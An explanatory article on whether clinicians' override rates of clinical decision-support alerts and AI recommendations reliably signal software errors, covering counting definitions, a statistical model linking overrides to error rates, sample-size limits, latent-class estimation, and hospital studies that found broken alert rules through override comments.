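# Clinician override rates as a signal of failure in AI decision support

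## What is an override, and how is its rate counted?

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient, using fixed rules or a model trained on data. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, the program in which doctors and nurses read charts, write notes and order drugs. An override is a recorded decision not to follow a recommendation the software has shown. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations shown, for a stated period and group of users.

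Researchers have counted overrides of drug alerts for about two decades, and many guidance documents now propose monitoring the same rate for signs that an AI system is failing. The reasoning is that if clinicians who know the patient keep rejecting the advice, there may be something wrong with it. Whether the rate reliably indicates failure depends first on how it is calculated, and two hospitals that both report 60% may have counted quite different things.

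### What a rejection leaves in the record

A doctor might order an antibiotic that is on the patient's allergy list, which triggers an alert on the screen. This is an interruptive alert, which *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* defines as a pop-up that requires the user to act or acknowledge. If the doctor keeps the order, the database records an override, along with the alert and the time. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports 65,616 overrides out of 102,887 medication alerts in an academic emergency department, a rate of 63.8%.

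A risk score leaves much less of a record. Suppose a trained model estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the software shows the number in a column of the ward's patient list. A doctor who thinks the number is too high carries on working. The doctor has no button to press and often no specific recommendation to refuse, so the record shows only the score and any orders that followed. A hospital can define an override by choosing a threshold, an expected action and a time limit. For example, it could count every patient whose score passed 0.6 and who had no blood culture within three hours. Each choice affects the rate. The count also combines doctors who never opened the list, disagreed with the score or had already treated the infection. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from the US regulator of health-record software,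 ties its feedback function to alerts, warnings and similar support that the software actively presents during the clinician's work, and a number in a column hardly fits that description.

Including passive alerts in the denominator can make the override rate misleadingly low. The hospital in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* logged 51.1 million alert events in the first half of 2023. Passive or undisplayed alerts produced 92.7% of them, and interruptive alerts produced only 3.7 million. The hospital calculates its override rate by dividing the number of events that users did not accept or acknowledge by the number of alerts presented to users. If it divided by all 51.1 million events instead, the rate would be about 7% even if clinicians overrode every interruptive alert.

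Suggestions from a language model fall between the pop-up and the silent score. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool named AI Consult, in which a general-purpose language model reads the notes as the clinician moves from one field to the next and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow is an optional comment. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before changing the decision or leaving it alone. If the clinician changes it, the model runs again. Penda inferred rejection from the last colour on file. Its "left in red" rate, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), is the share of visits in which the final model call in any category was red.

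Unlike a rate of dismissed pop-ups, that measure needs no click. Penda could therefore also compute a baseline from clinicians who never saw the alerts, because the software ran silently in the background of their visits. At the start of the rollout, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. So this system produces a "left in red" rate of up to 40% when nobody reads the alerts, and only the gap between the groups reflects a response to them.

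### Why hospitals count clicks

Hospitals would like to know how often the recommendations are wrong, but that information comes late, for only a fraction of patients, or never. Penda's systems captured over 8,000 model calls a day, while patient outcomes came from telephone calls eight days after the visit, and Korom and colleagues had structured outcomes for about 38% of visits. A patient's report of feeling better does not show that the advice was right, since most coughs clear up whatever the clinic does. The wait is longer in chronic illness, where *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to train clinical AI on overrides, gives blood pressure at 30 days and hospital admission within 90 days as typical outcomes.

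The other way to identify errors is expert review, which is expensive and noisy. For the Nairobi study, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An override costs nothing to collect and is available immediately, which explains why hospitals use the rate but is not evidence that the rate tracks errors.

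### One alert, several rates

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the records of a single rule-based alert and shows how much the definition of an override matters. The alert was for patients with chronic kidney disease whose blood pressure stayed high, and it ran in a trial across 15 primary care clinics from February 2021 to February 2022. It appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, and offered pre-ticked orders for a blood-pressure drug and a blood test, and an optional electronic referral to a kidney specialist. To get past it, the doctor had to accept it, choose "remind me next visit", or override it with a reason from a list.

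The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times and deferred it 182 times. The rate is about 60% if only overrides count as rejections, and about 74% if deferrals do too.

Either figure is defensible. A doctor who deferred did not act on the advice that day, and deferring was the only way to leave the alert without giving a justification, so some doctors may have used it to get around the alert. In 18 of the 182 cases, the doctor deferred again at the next visit. But a doctor with a patient in pain and ten minutes left may well want the reminder later. The override reasons do not help distinguish overrides from deferrals, because most of them are also postponements. "Will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283), "will review chart" (188) and "will discuss with patient" (179) make up 650 of the 742. Plain disagreement appears mostly in the free-text comments, where doctors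 noted, for example, that the patient had reacted badly to the drug before or did not have kidney disease.

The acceptances are no more reliable, because clicking "accept" only put the orders in a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors put the blood test in the basket in 28.2% of firings and signed 32.5% of those orders, so they signed it in about 9% of firings. No doctor signed a referral to the kidney specialist.

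| What counts as not following the alert | Share of 1,243 firings |
|---|---|
| Override with a reason | 60% |
| Override or deferral | 74% |
| No blood test signed from within the alert | about 91% |
| No specialist referral signed from within the alert | 100% |

These categories also overlap. A doctor could place an order and pick an override reason in the same box, and Samal and colleagues could not tell how often that happened. It must have happened sometimes, because overrides, deferrals and blood-test orders add up to more than 102% of firings.

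Doctors who received the alert placed and signed orders in line with its advice more often than doctors in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure fell significantly more, even though all four figures make the alert look like a failure. Samal and colleagues infer that some doctors closed the alert and then followed its recommendation through the ordinary ordering screen. A log that covers only the alert would record those cases as overrides.

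### Deferring, editing, ignoring, undoing

Deferrals also cause trouble outside that trial, because a postponed alert fires again and inflates the denominator, as *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found with reminders about smoking. If a doctor postpones an alert three times and then accepts it, the alert has fired four times. The override rate is 75% if deferrals count as overrides and 0% if they do not, though the patient eventually got what the alert recommended. Published studies do not always separate deferrals from overrides. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* lists its own override rate of 78.2% alongside earlier results that include a figure of 78.1% for alerts that clinicians initially deferred.

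Modifying is common wherever the advice has several parts. When an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult in a later trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reported that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate is therefore 23% or 80%, depending on where the partial cases go. (Edits to the text that a language model drafts raise the same problem.)

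A clinician who ignores a recommendation, rather than dismissing it, never interacts with it, and some systems keep no record of this. CDS Hooks, a standard from the health-data standards body HL7 for connecting record software to outside decision-support services, delivers advice as "cards" and lets the record software report each card as accepted or overridden. If the clinician does not interact with a card, the service receives no report, partly because the clinician may still act on it later. Suppose a service shows 100 cards, of which clinicians accept 10, dismiss 20 and ignore 70. The service's developer sees only the 30 responses and computes an override rate of 67%. The hospital, which knows that 100 cards were shown, computes 20%. If every card not accepted counts as an override, the rate is 90%.

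*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who had apparently heeded a medication alert went on to prescribe the same drug again. The study therefore reclassified an acceptance as an override if the same patient received an identical prescription within 48 hours. An earlier study by the same group used a simpler definition without this rule, so the override rates in the two papers are not comparable even though they come from the same team.

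### What a log entry needs to hold

Most of these ambiguities can be sorted out afterwards, provided the log holds enough. The US certification rule for record software, as *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces it, sets a minimum for exported feedback on evidence-based alerts: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. That is a reasonable start, but it leaves out two things that the cases above call for, the version of the system and what the clinician did later. A usable entry would hold:

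- the recommendation as the clinician saw it, in full, since a language model may word its advice differently each time and an alert's name will not recover the content;
- the system version, including thresholds and prompts (Penda adjusted both during the first month of its rollout, so a single rate for that month mixes several systems);
- the user's role, because in the emergency department above residents overrode 64% of alerts and faculty 56%, and a change in who is on shift can shift the rate by itself;
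- the time of display and the time of response;
- the response, with separate values for accepted, modified, deferred, dismissed and no response;
- the reason, as a code and as free text (the HL7 standard makes it optional);
- the later action: whether the clinician signed the order, reversed it, or placed an equivalent one elsewhere.

The log also needs a row for every recommendation shown, including those that drew no reaction, because otherwise the denominator of the override rate is a guess. Singh and colleagues would add the patient's state at the time and the eventual outcome. Both are worth having, but hospitals turn to overrides because they lack outcome data.

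### Two readings of a high rate

Override rates for medication alerts are usually high, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found averages from 46% to 96%. If the overrides are counted correctly, one explanation for a high rate is that the system is at fault. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* says clinicians override over 90% of allergy alerts because the alerts are not specific enough. On this explanation, the overrides are mostly sound judgement, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* adds that clinicians often know things about the patient that the structured record does not contain.

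The other explanation for a high rate is that clinicians are not paying attention to the alerts. When Penda found that clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many visits in red as clinicians without it, its staff reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally high in quality, and concluded that clinicians were not following good advice. They listed three possible reasons for a high rate, and only the third involves judging the recommendation: clinicians were not seeing the alerts, were not reading them, or were reading them and deciding against the advice.

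Frequent overrides can mean that the alerts are poor, which calls for fewer and better alerts, or that clinicians are dismissing good alerts, which calls for more coaching. Both can be true of the same ward, since a long run of poor alerts may teach people to stop reading the good ones. Penda chose between these explanations by checking whether the alerts were right, which can't be determined from a count of overrides.

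## What can a change in the override rate say about the error rate?

A short equation separates the quality of the advice from the way clinicians respond to it. A hospital can use it to work out how much the override rate should change when the software gets worse, and under what conditions the rate will fall instead of rising.

### The override equation

Suppose a tool shows 1,000 recommendations in a month, and 50 of them are wrong for the patient by some independent standard, so the error rate, e, is 5%. Clinicians override 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, so the override-when-wrong rate, d, is 60%. They also override 95 of the 950 correct ones, so the override-when-right rate, f, is 10%. The log holds 125 overrides, so the override rate, O, is 12.5%. These percentages and the variations that follow are illustrative. Real values of d and f have to come from experiments or expert review.

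In words, the override rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong, times the chance that clinicians override a wrong one, plus the share that are right, times the chance that they override a right one:

O = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Epidemiologists use the same equation for screening tests, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the law of total probability. An override works like a positive test for a wrong recommendation, with d as the test's sensitivity and f as its false-positive rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly treats human oversight as a signal detection problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the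 example, the override rate is two and a half times the error rate.

The equation also gives the chance that an overridden recommendation was wrong, which is e·d divided by O. In this example it is 30 out of 125, or 24%, so the other 76% of overrides rejected correct advice. A hospital that counted every override as a software error would greatly overstate the software's error rate. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, noted the same bias in early work on computer diagnosis, which overstated the computer's errors because researchers assumed the physician's diagnosis was correct.

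Overrides are still a reasonable place to look for errors. A reviewer will find an error in about one in four overridden recommendations, compared with one in twenty in a random sample. But a reviewer who reads only overrides will miss the 20 wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted.

### What happens when errors double

Rewriting the equation as O = f + e·(d − f) shows that errors affect the override rate only in proportion to the gap between d and f. If the gap is 50 percentage points, each one-point rise in the error rate adds half a point to the override rate. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the override rate rises from 12.5% to 15%.

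That is a small rise for a serious deterioration, and a slight change in clinicians' behaviour can produce the same rise. If the software did not change and f rose from 10% to 12.6%, the override rate would also reach 15%. Because most recommendations are correct, a change in how often clinicians override correct ones changes the overall override rate by almost as many percentage points.

The rise to 15% also depends on d and f staying constant. Clinicians who have worked for months with a tool that is usually right may check its advice less and accept more of it. If this lowers d to 40% and f to 8% while errors double, the override rate falls to 11.2%.

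| | Before | Errors double | Errors double and clinicians check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Override-when-wrong rate (d) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Override-when-right rate (f) | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Override rate (O) | 12.5% | 15% | 11.2% |
| Chance that an overridden recommendation was wrong | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, per 1,000 shown | 20 | 40 | 60 |

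A manager who watched only the override rate would correctly conclude that clinicians had come to trust the tool, but would miss that they now accept three times as many wrong recommendations.

Habit can also push the override rate up if clinicians learn to dismiss a pop-up without reading it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* examined six newly launched rule-based reminders in primary care and found only one whose acceptance peaked early and then dropped. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere.

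### Many error rates fit one override rate

The hospital observes O and wants e, but it doesn't know d or f either. One equation cannot fix three unknowns, and the range of answers that fit is very wide. All of these combinations give an override rate of 12.5%:

| Error rate (e) | Override-when-wrong rate (d) | Override-when-right rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 12.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 10% |
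| 12.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |

So the software might be perfect, or half of its recommendations might be wrong. The observed override rate limits the possible values of d and f but leaves the error rate open. It is a weighted average of d and f, so it has to lie between them. Clinicians who override 12.5% of all recommendations, for example, cannot be overriding 20% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones.

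Both explanations for a very high override rate can satisfy the equation. Suppose clinicians override 90.4% of alerts. It could be that 90% of the alerts are wrong, and clinicians override 98% of those and 22% of the correct ones. It could also be that only 5% are wrong, and clinicians override nearly everything, including 98% of the wrong alerts and 90% of the correct ones.

Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues describe an early-career clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without critical evaluation, and they treat her acceptances as nearly uninformative. That is fair in her case, because she would accept wrong advice about as readily as right advice. But if 5% of recommendations are wrong, a careful clinician who overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones will also accept about 95% overall, so the acceptance rate can't distinguish the two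 clinicians.

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) give a related hypothetical example in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. An AI system that grades clinical notes disagrees with clinicians on 10 notes out of 100, missing five unsafe notes and wrongly flagging five safe ones. Agreement is 90% however many notes are unsafe, but the system catches 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 and none if there are only the five it missed.

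Collecting more override rates does not solve this. Even on the generous assumption that d and f are the same on every ward and in every month, two wards give two override rates but four unknowns (d, f and an error rate for each ward). Each additional ward or month adds one override rate and one unknown error rate, so there are always two more unknowns than observations.

### Correcting the rate with known values of d and f

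If the hospital did know d and f, it could solve the equation for the error rate:

e = (O − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the 1978 paper. In the example, it gives an error rate of (12.5 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 5%. But the hospital needs to know f precisely, because small errors in f change the estimate a lot. If the true f is 8% instead of 10%, the error rate is 8.7% with the same override rate. If f is 12%, the error rate is about 1%. If f is 13%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the assumed values cannot have produced the observed override rate.

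Edwards and colleagues give a real example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 were positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected women. A hospital that estimated f from a few dozen correct recommendations would have the same problem.

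Researchers also use this correction when language models grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled, and then applies the formula. The correction can fail when the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less even if there are errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model grader in a live transaction system flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A hospital would get the same estimate for a ward where clinicians had stopped overriding altogether.

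For monitoring, an outdated calibration is the more worrying problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the effect of reusing one calibration for two language models whose answers the graders handle differently. On biology questions, the graders separated right from wrong answers much better for one model than for the other. The corrected comparison then gave the wrong direction for the difference between the models, with high confidence.

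Two periods on one ward can differ in the same way. Suppose the hospital carefully measured d as 60% and f as 10% at launch, and still uses those values after clinicians have begun to check less. The override rate is now 11.2%, so the formula gives an error rate of 2.4%. The hospital would report that the error rate had halved, although it had actually doubled.

### When clinicians override nearly everything

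In the ward where clinicians dismiss nearly everything, they override 98% of wrong recommendations (d) and 90% of right ones (f). If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the override rate rises only from 90.4% to 90.8%. The rise is small because of a ceiling effect, since d cannot exceed 100% and so can be at most 10 points above f. An override is also weak evidence that a particular recommendation was wrong. At the 5% error rate, 5.4% of overridden recommendations are wrong, barely more than the 5% of all recommendations.

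Very high override rates are common among rule-based drug alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports that primary care clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts, and notes the resulting floor effect, meaning that acceptance had little room to fall further. If the override rate is 99% and 5% of alerts are wrong, then f, the share of correct alerts that clinicians override, must be at least 98.9%. Doubling the errors could then raise the override rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

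A high override rate can respond more than this to a change in the error rate. In the hospital where 90% of alerts are wrong, clinicians reject 98% of the wrong alerts (d) and 22% of the correct ones (f), a gap of 76 points. If the hospital fixed half the faulty alerts, so that 45% were wrong, the override rate would fall from 90.4% to about 56%. For a given drop in the error rate, the size of the fall depends on the gap between d and f, which the hospital cannot determine from the override rate alone.

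Even a clear change near the ceiling is hard to interpret. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites two academic medical centres where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, a rise very unlikely to be due to chance. If d was 98% and f was 80% throughout, the error rate could have risen from about 18% to 42%. The same override rates could also mean that the error rate stayed at 10% and d at 98%, while f rose from about 82% to 86%.

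### How many recommendations a hospital needs

Override rates also fluctuate by chance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that senior clinicians and safety teams should watch for clusters of clinician overrides, among other signals, and separate random variation from systematic bias or drift. How well they can do this depends on the number of AI recommendations.

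For a comparison of two periods, the usual target is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for two proportions then puts the number needed in each period at about

7.85 × [O₁(1 − O₁) + O₂(1 − O₂)] / (O₂ − O₁)²

where O₁ and O₂ are the two override rates. To detect the rise from 12.5% to 15%, a hospital needs about 3,000 recommendations per period. To detect the rise from 90.4% to 90.8%, it needs about 83,500. The change is roughly a sixth as large, and the requirement grows with the inverse square of the change.

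A single alert can take years to fire 3,000 times. The kidney-disease alert fired 1,243 times in a year, so it would take nearly two and a half years to reach 3,000 firings and 67 years to reach 83,500. A hospital could pool all its alerts to get a larger sample, but that would dilute the effect of one alert's failure. If the failing alert produces 2% of all recommendations and the others have the same starting override rate, the 2.5-point rise becomes a 0.05-point rise in the pooled rate, and detecting it would take nearly 7 million recommendations per period.

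More data doesn't help if clinicians' behaviour has also changed. In the example where errors double and clinicians check less, the override rate falls from 12.5% to 11.2%. About 9,700 recommendations per period are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, so a large hospital would become more confident that things were improving even though errors had doubled.

These numbers are also too low, because the formula treats every recommendation as independent, and repeated alerts are far from independent. In the primary care study, about a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year. When the clinician had overridden the first alert, the chance of overriding a later one was 99.9%, compared with 58.4% when the clinician had accepted the first. For reminders about recommended care, the figures were 87.9% and 51.9%. So the tenth override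 of the same alert adds almost no information to the first. Errors also repeat, because one mistaken entry on an allergy list can trigger the same wrong alert at every refill.

Clinicians also differ in how often they accept reminders. In that study the middle half accepted between 12% and 28%, so two answers from the same clinician are more alike than answers from two different clinicians. If each clinician answers 50 recommendations per period and the correlation between two answers from the same clinician is 0.1, the usual correction for clustered data multiplies the required sample by 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, raising it from 3,000 recommendations to almost 18,000. Comparing clinicians with their own earlier records offsets some of this increase. Counting only the first alert for each patient removes most of the repeats but also makes the sample smaller.

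### Estimating accuracy from two raters without a reference answer

Statisticians can use a latent-class model to estimate the accuracy of two imperfect tests when nobody knows the true answer. In such a model, each patient's true state is a hidden variable that the analyst infers from the pattern of results. The method seems well suited to a hospital that has both the software's and the clinician's judgement on the same patients.

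Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two tests by giving both tests to everyone in two populations. The results for each population form a table with four cells (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement). The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the prevalence of the disease in each population. The six numbers can determine the six unknowns if the prevalences differ, each test has the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests make their errors independently among patients with the same true disease state. The equations still have two solutions, one with sick and healthy swapped, and the analyst chooses the one in which the tests do better than chance.

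They tried it on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district where infection was rare and 1,322 from a study at a sanatorium where it was common. Without using laboratory culture results, they estimated that the newer test had a false-negative rate of 3.1%. This was very close to the 3.3% rate among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a culture had proved.

The first difficulty in applying the method to decision support is incomplete data. An alert that fires only when the software finds a problem leaves no record for the other patients, so two of the four cells are missing. A risk score or image reader that gives an answer for every patient avoids this, if the hospital also records the clinician's judgement each time.

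The independence assumption is harder to justify. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But a clinician who accepts or overrides a recommendation has already seen it and can be swayed by it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, while a clinician working alone would miss 20% of the sick and wrongly diagnose 10% of the healthy. Suppose also that the clinician adopts the model's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise. Even with unlimited data from two wards, the Hui–Walter method would put both of the model's error rates at about 4.4% instead of 10%, because it counts copied answers as independent confirmation. If the clinician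 always copied the model, the model would appear perfect. The analyst would get no warning, because the method fits six unknowns to six observed numbers and can match them exactly.

A clinician and a model can also make dependent errors when neither copies the other. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that tests often work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same biomarker. Similarly, a clinician and a model that read the same chart share its mistakes. Severe cases are also easier for everyone to spot. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four tests that shared errors among infected people and a fifth that shared no errors with the others. When the analysis assumed that all five were independent, the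 95% intervals for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of the simulations. By the same logic, if an independent reviewer is added to a clinician and a model that share errors, the reviewer could appear to be the inaccurate one.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring dependence between two tests generally caused little bias, even when a shared characteristic had a moderate effect on both. That is reassuring about case severity, but a clinician who reads the AI's answer before giving their own links the two more directly than a shared characteristic does. Analysts can include dependence in the statistical model, but Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests*, note that classical methods then need at least four tests.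 A hospital log has only two, the AI and the clinician. Bayesian methods work with fewer tests if analysts supply prior estimates of the error rates, but those are the rates the hospital is trying to find.

If clinicians recorded their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, they could not copy it, but mistakes in the chart could still mislead both. The more direct remedy is an audit in which independent reviewers judge a random sample of cases, including ones where the clinician accepted the advice, without seeing the software's answer.

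## Have override records exposed broken decision support?

A clinician who overrides an alert can often type a comment, and at least two hospital groups have found broken alerts by reading those comments. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to notice that some comments were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then systematically checked whether such comments pointed to real faults. All the alerts they studied came from fixed rules.

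### The Partners study

A single rule can produce thousands of alerts. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules at Partners fired at least once. Aaron and colleagues kept the 120 rules that had at least 10 override comments, 36,369 in all. They randomly sampled 50 comments from each rule, or took all of them if there were fewer, which gave them 4,868 comments to read.

One reviewer compared what clinicians had written in the sample with the patient's chart, the stored data and the rule's logic. The reviewer called a rule "broken" if at least one alert had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the rule had worked as written but had missed an important fact in the chart at least once, the reviewer labeled it "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer checked the findings for every rule, and the two discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.

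Aaron and colleagues found that 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were not broken, so 75 of the 120 rules (62.5%) had some kind of malfunction. Those 75 rules are 27% of all the rules that fired. They treat this figure as a lower bound because they did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments.

Sixty-two broken rules is a lot, but the study counted a rule as broken after a single misfire. A rule that went wrong once in 50 sampled cases counts the same as one that went wrong every time. The number of comments also matters, because a rule with 50 sampled comments gave the reviewer five times as many chances to find a misfire as a rule with 10. The study shows that these rules had error rates above zero, but it doesn't show how high the rates were.

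### How comments led to a faulty potassium alert

Digoxin is a heart drug that becomes more toxic when the patient's potassium is low. Partners had a rule that was supposed to fire if a patient on digoxin had a potassium level below 3.0 or no potassium result from the last 90 days. Some clinicians who overrode it wrote that the patient's potassium was fine. One comment read "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is potassium). In another, the clinician complained that the alert showed no potassium on file when the test had been done.

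The reviewers looked up the laboratory results and found that the potassium field sometimes held text instead of a number. A laboratory might enter "hemolyzed", which means that red blood cells had burst in the sample and spoiled the measurement. Any such text triggered the rule, even if the patient had no low result in the past 90 days.

The team that maintains the rules changed the logic so that only a numeric value below 3.0 would trigger the alert. The number of alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Some of the 503 weekly alerts that disappeared may have been reminders the rule was meant to give, because the new logic, taken literally, also drops the reminder for patients who have had no recent potassium test.

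Aaron and colleagues describe two more cases in which clinicians identified the fault almost exactly in their comments. In one, a rule recommended a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It also fired for patients on carvedilol, which is a beta blocker, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class of "alpha/beta blockers" that the rule did not include. Clinicians wrote "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". The team had already added the missing class and made several other changes by the time of the investigation, so the effect of that repair on the number of alerts is unknown.

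The other rule reminded clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine, a drug that suppresses the immune system. It also fired for cyclosporine eye drops, which need no blood test. The team excluded the eye drops, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly, which suggests that eye-drop patients accounted for few of the alerts.

### Ranking the rules by their comments

A ranking could help staff at a hospital with hundreds of rules decide which to check first. Aaron and colleagues ranked the 120 rules in three ways and compared each ranking with the reviewers' verdicts, counting both "broken" and "could be improved" as malfunctions.

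- **Comment frequency** is the number of override comments divided by the number of times the rule fired.
- **Frustrated words** is the share of a rule's comments that contain a word, phrase or punctuation mark from a list of signs of annoyance. Aaron and colleagues started with a short list, searched the comments for matches, and added other expressions that they found there.
- **Naïve Bayes** is a simple statistical classifier that learns which words and pairs of words are typical of each category. An annotator marked 10 comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the classifier then labelled the rest. The ranking uses the share of each rule's comments that the classifier flagged.

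They measured each ranking by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one about 0.5. The 75 malfunctioning rules can be paired with the 45 sound ones in 3,375 ways, and the frustrated-word list put about 2,440 of those pairs in the right order.

They also counted how many of the top 20 rules had a malfunction. A random order would put about 12 malfunctioning rules in the top 20, because 62.5% of all the rules had a malfunction.

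| Ranking | AUC | Malfunctions in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.5 | about 6 | about 12 | about 19 |
| Comment frequency | 0.487 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Frustrated words | 0.723 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Naïve Bayes | 0.738 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

The word list's 16 out of 20 is only about four more than a random order would give. More surprisingly, ranking by comment frequency did no better than chance over the whole list and worse than chance at the top, so the rules that drew comments most often were more likely than average to be sound. A plausible reason is that clinicians also use the comment box to document their decisions, and they have reason to explain their response to some alerts even when those alerts are right.

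Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by comment frequency, not override rate, so this result does not show how well override rates would have identified the broken rules. Comment frequency is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that come with a comment, so the two measures can rank rules differently. Suppose clinicians override one rule 90% of the time and comment on 1% of those overrides, while they override another rule 30% of the time and comment on 10%. The comment frequencies are 0.9% and 3%, so the second rule ranks higher despite its much lower override rate.

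The verdicts used to score the rankings also have a problem, because the reviewers started from the comments and investigated a rule only if its comments suggested a fault. A broken rule whose users only wrote "will discuss with patient" would therefore count as sound. The word list and the classifier also detect complaints, so their results were bound to match the reviewers' verdicts to some extent. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and predict malfunctions only by proxy.

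The "broken" verdicts are more trustworthy than the AUCs because the reviewers confirmed each one by checking the chart and the rule's logic. A proper test of the rankings would need an independent audit of randomly chosen alerts by reviewers who had not seen the comments.

Partners did not keep the classifier. It was barely better than the word list and needed much more labelling, and the comments averaged only 25 characters, so people could read them all. The maintenance team now gets a daily email with every override comment from the previous 24 hours, and the word list highlights those that express frustration.

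### Four repairs at two hospital groups

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked in routine use at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Teams at both institutions read override comments daily. They also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on every alert, and clinicians who clicked one could send the team a written comment. The study covers rule-based alerts but not drug-interaction warnings or predictive models.

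Rubins and colleagues give the period as 30 months, although their start and end dates, January 2019 and June 2022, are 41 months apart. In that time the alerts fired about 47 million times, and clinicians left 623,270 override comments, about 1.3 per 100 firings. They rated alerts by clicking a face only 6,795 times and added a written comment to 2,639 of those ratings.

Comment rates can be very different for a single alert. The kidney-disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied drew 98 comments from 1,243 firings, about six times as many per firing, even though it helped lower patients' blood pressure. Clinicians often wrote that another doctor should handle the problem or that the alert disrupted the visit. Many comments like these would not mean that the software was malfunctioning.

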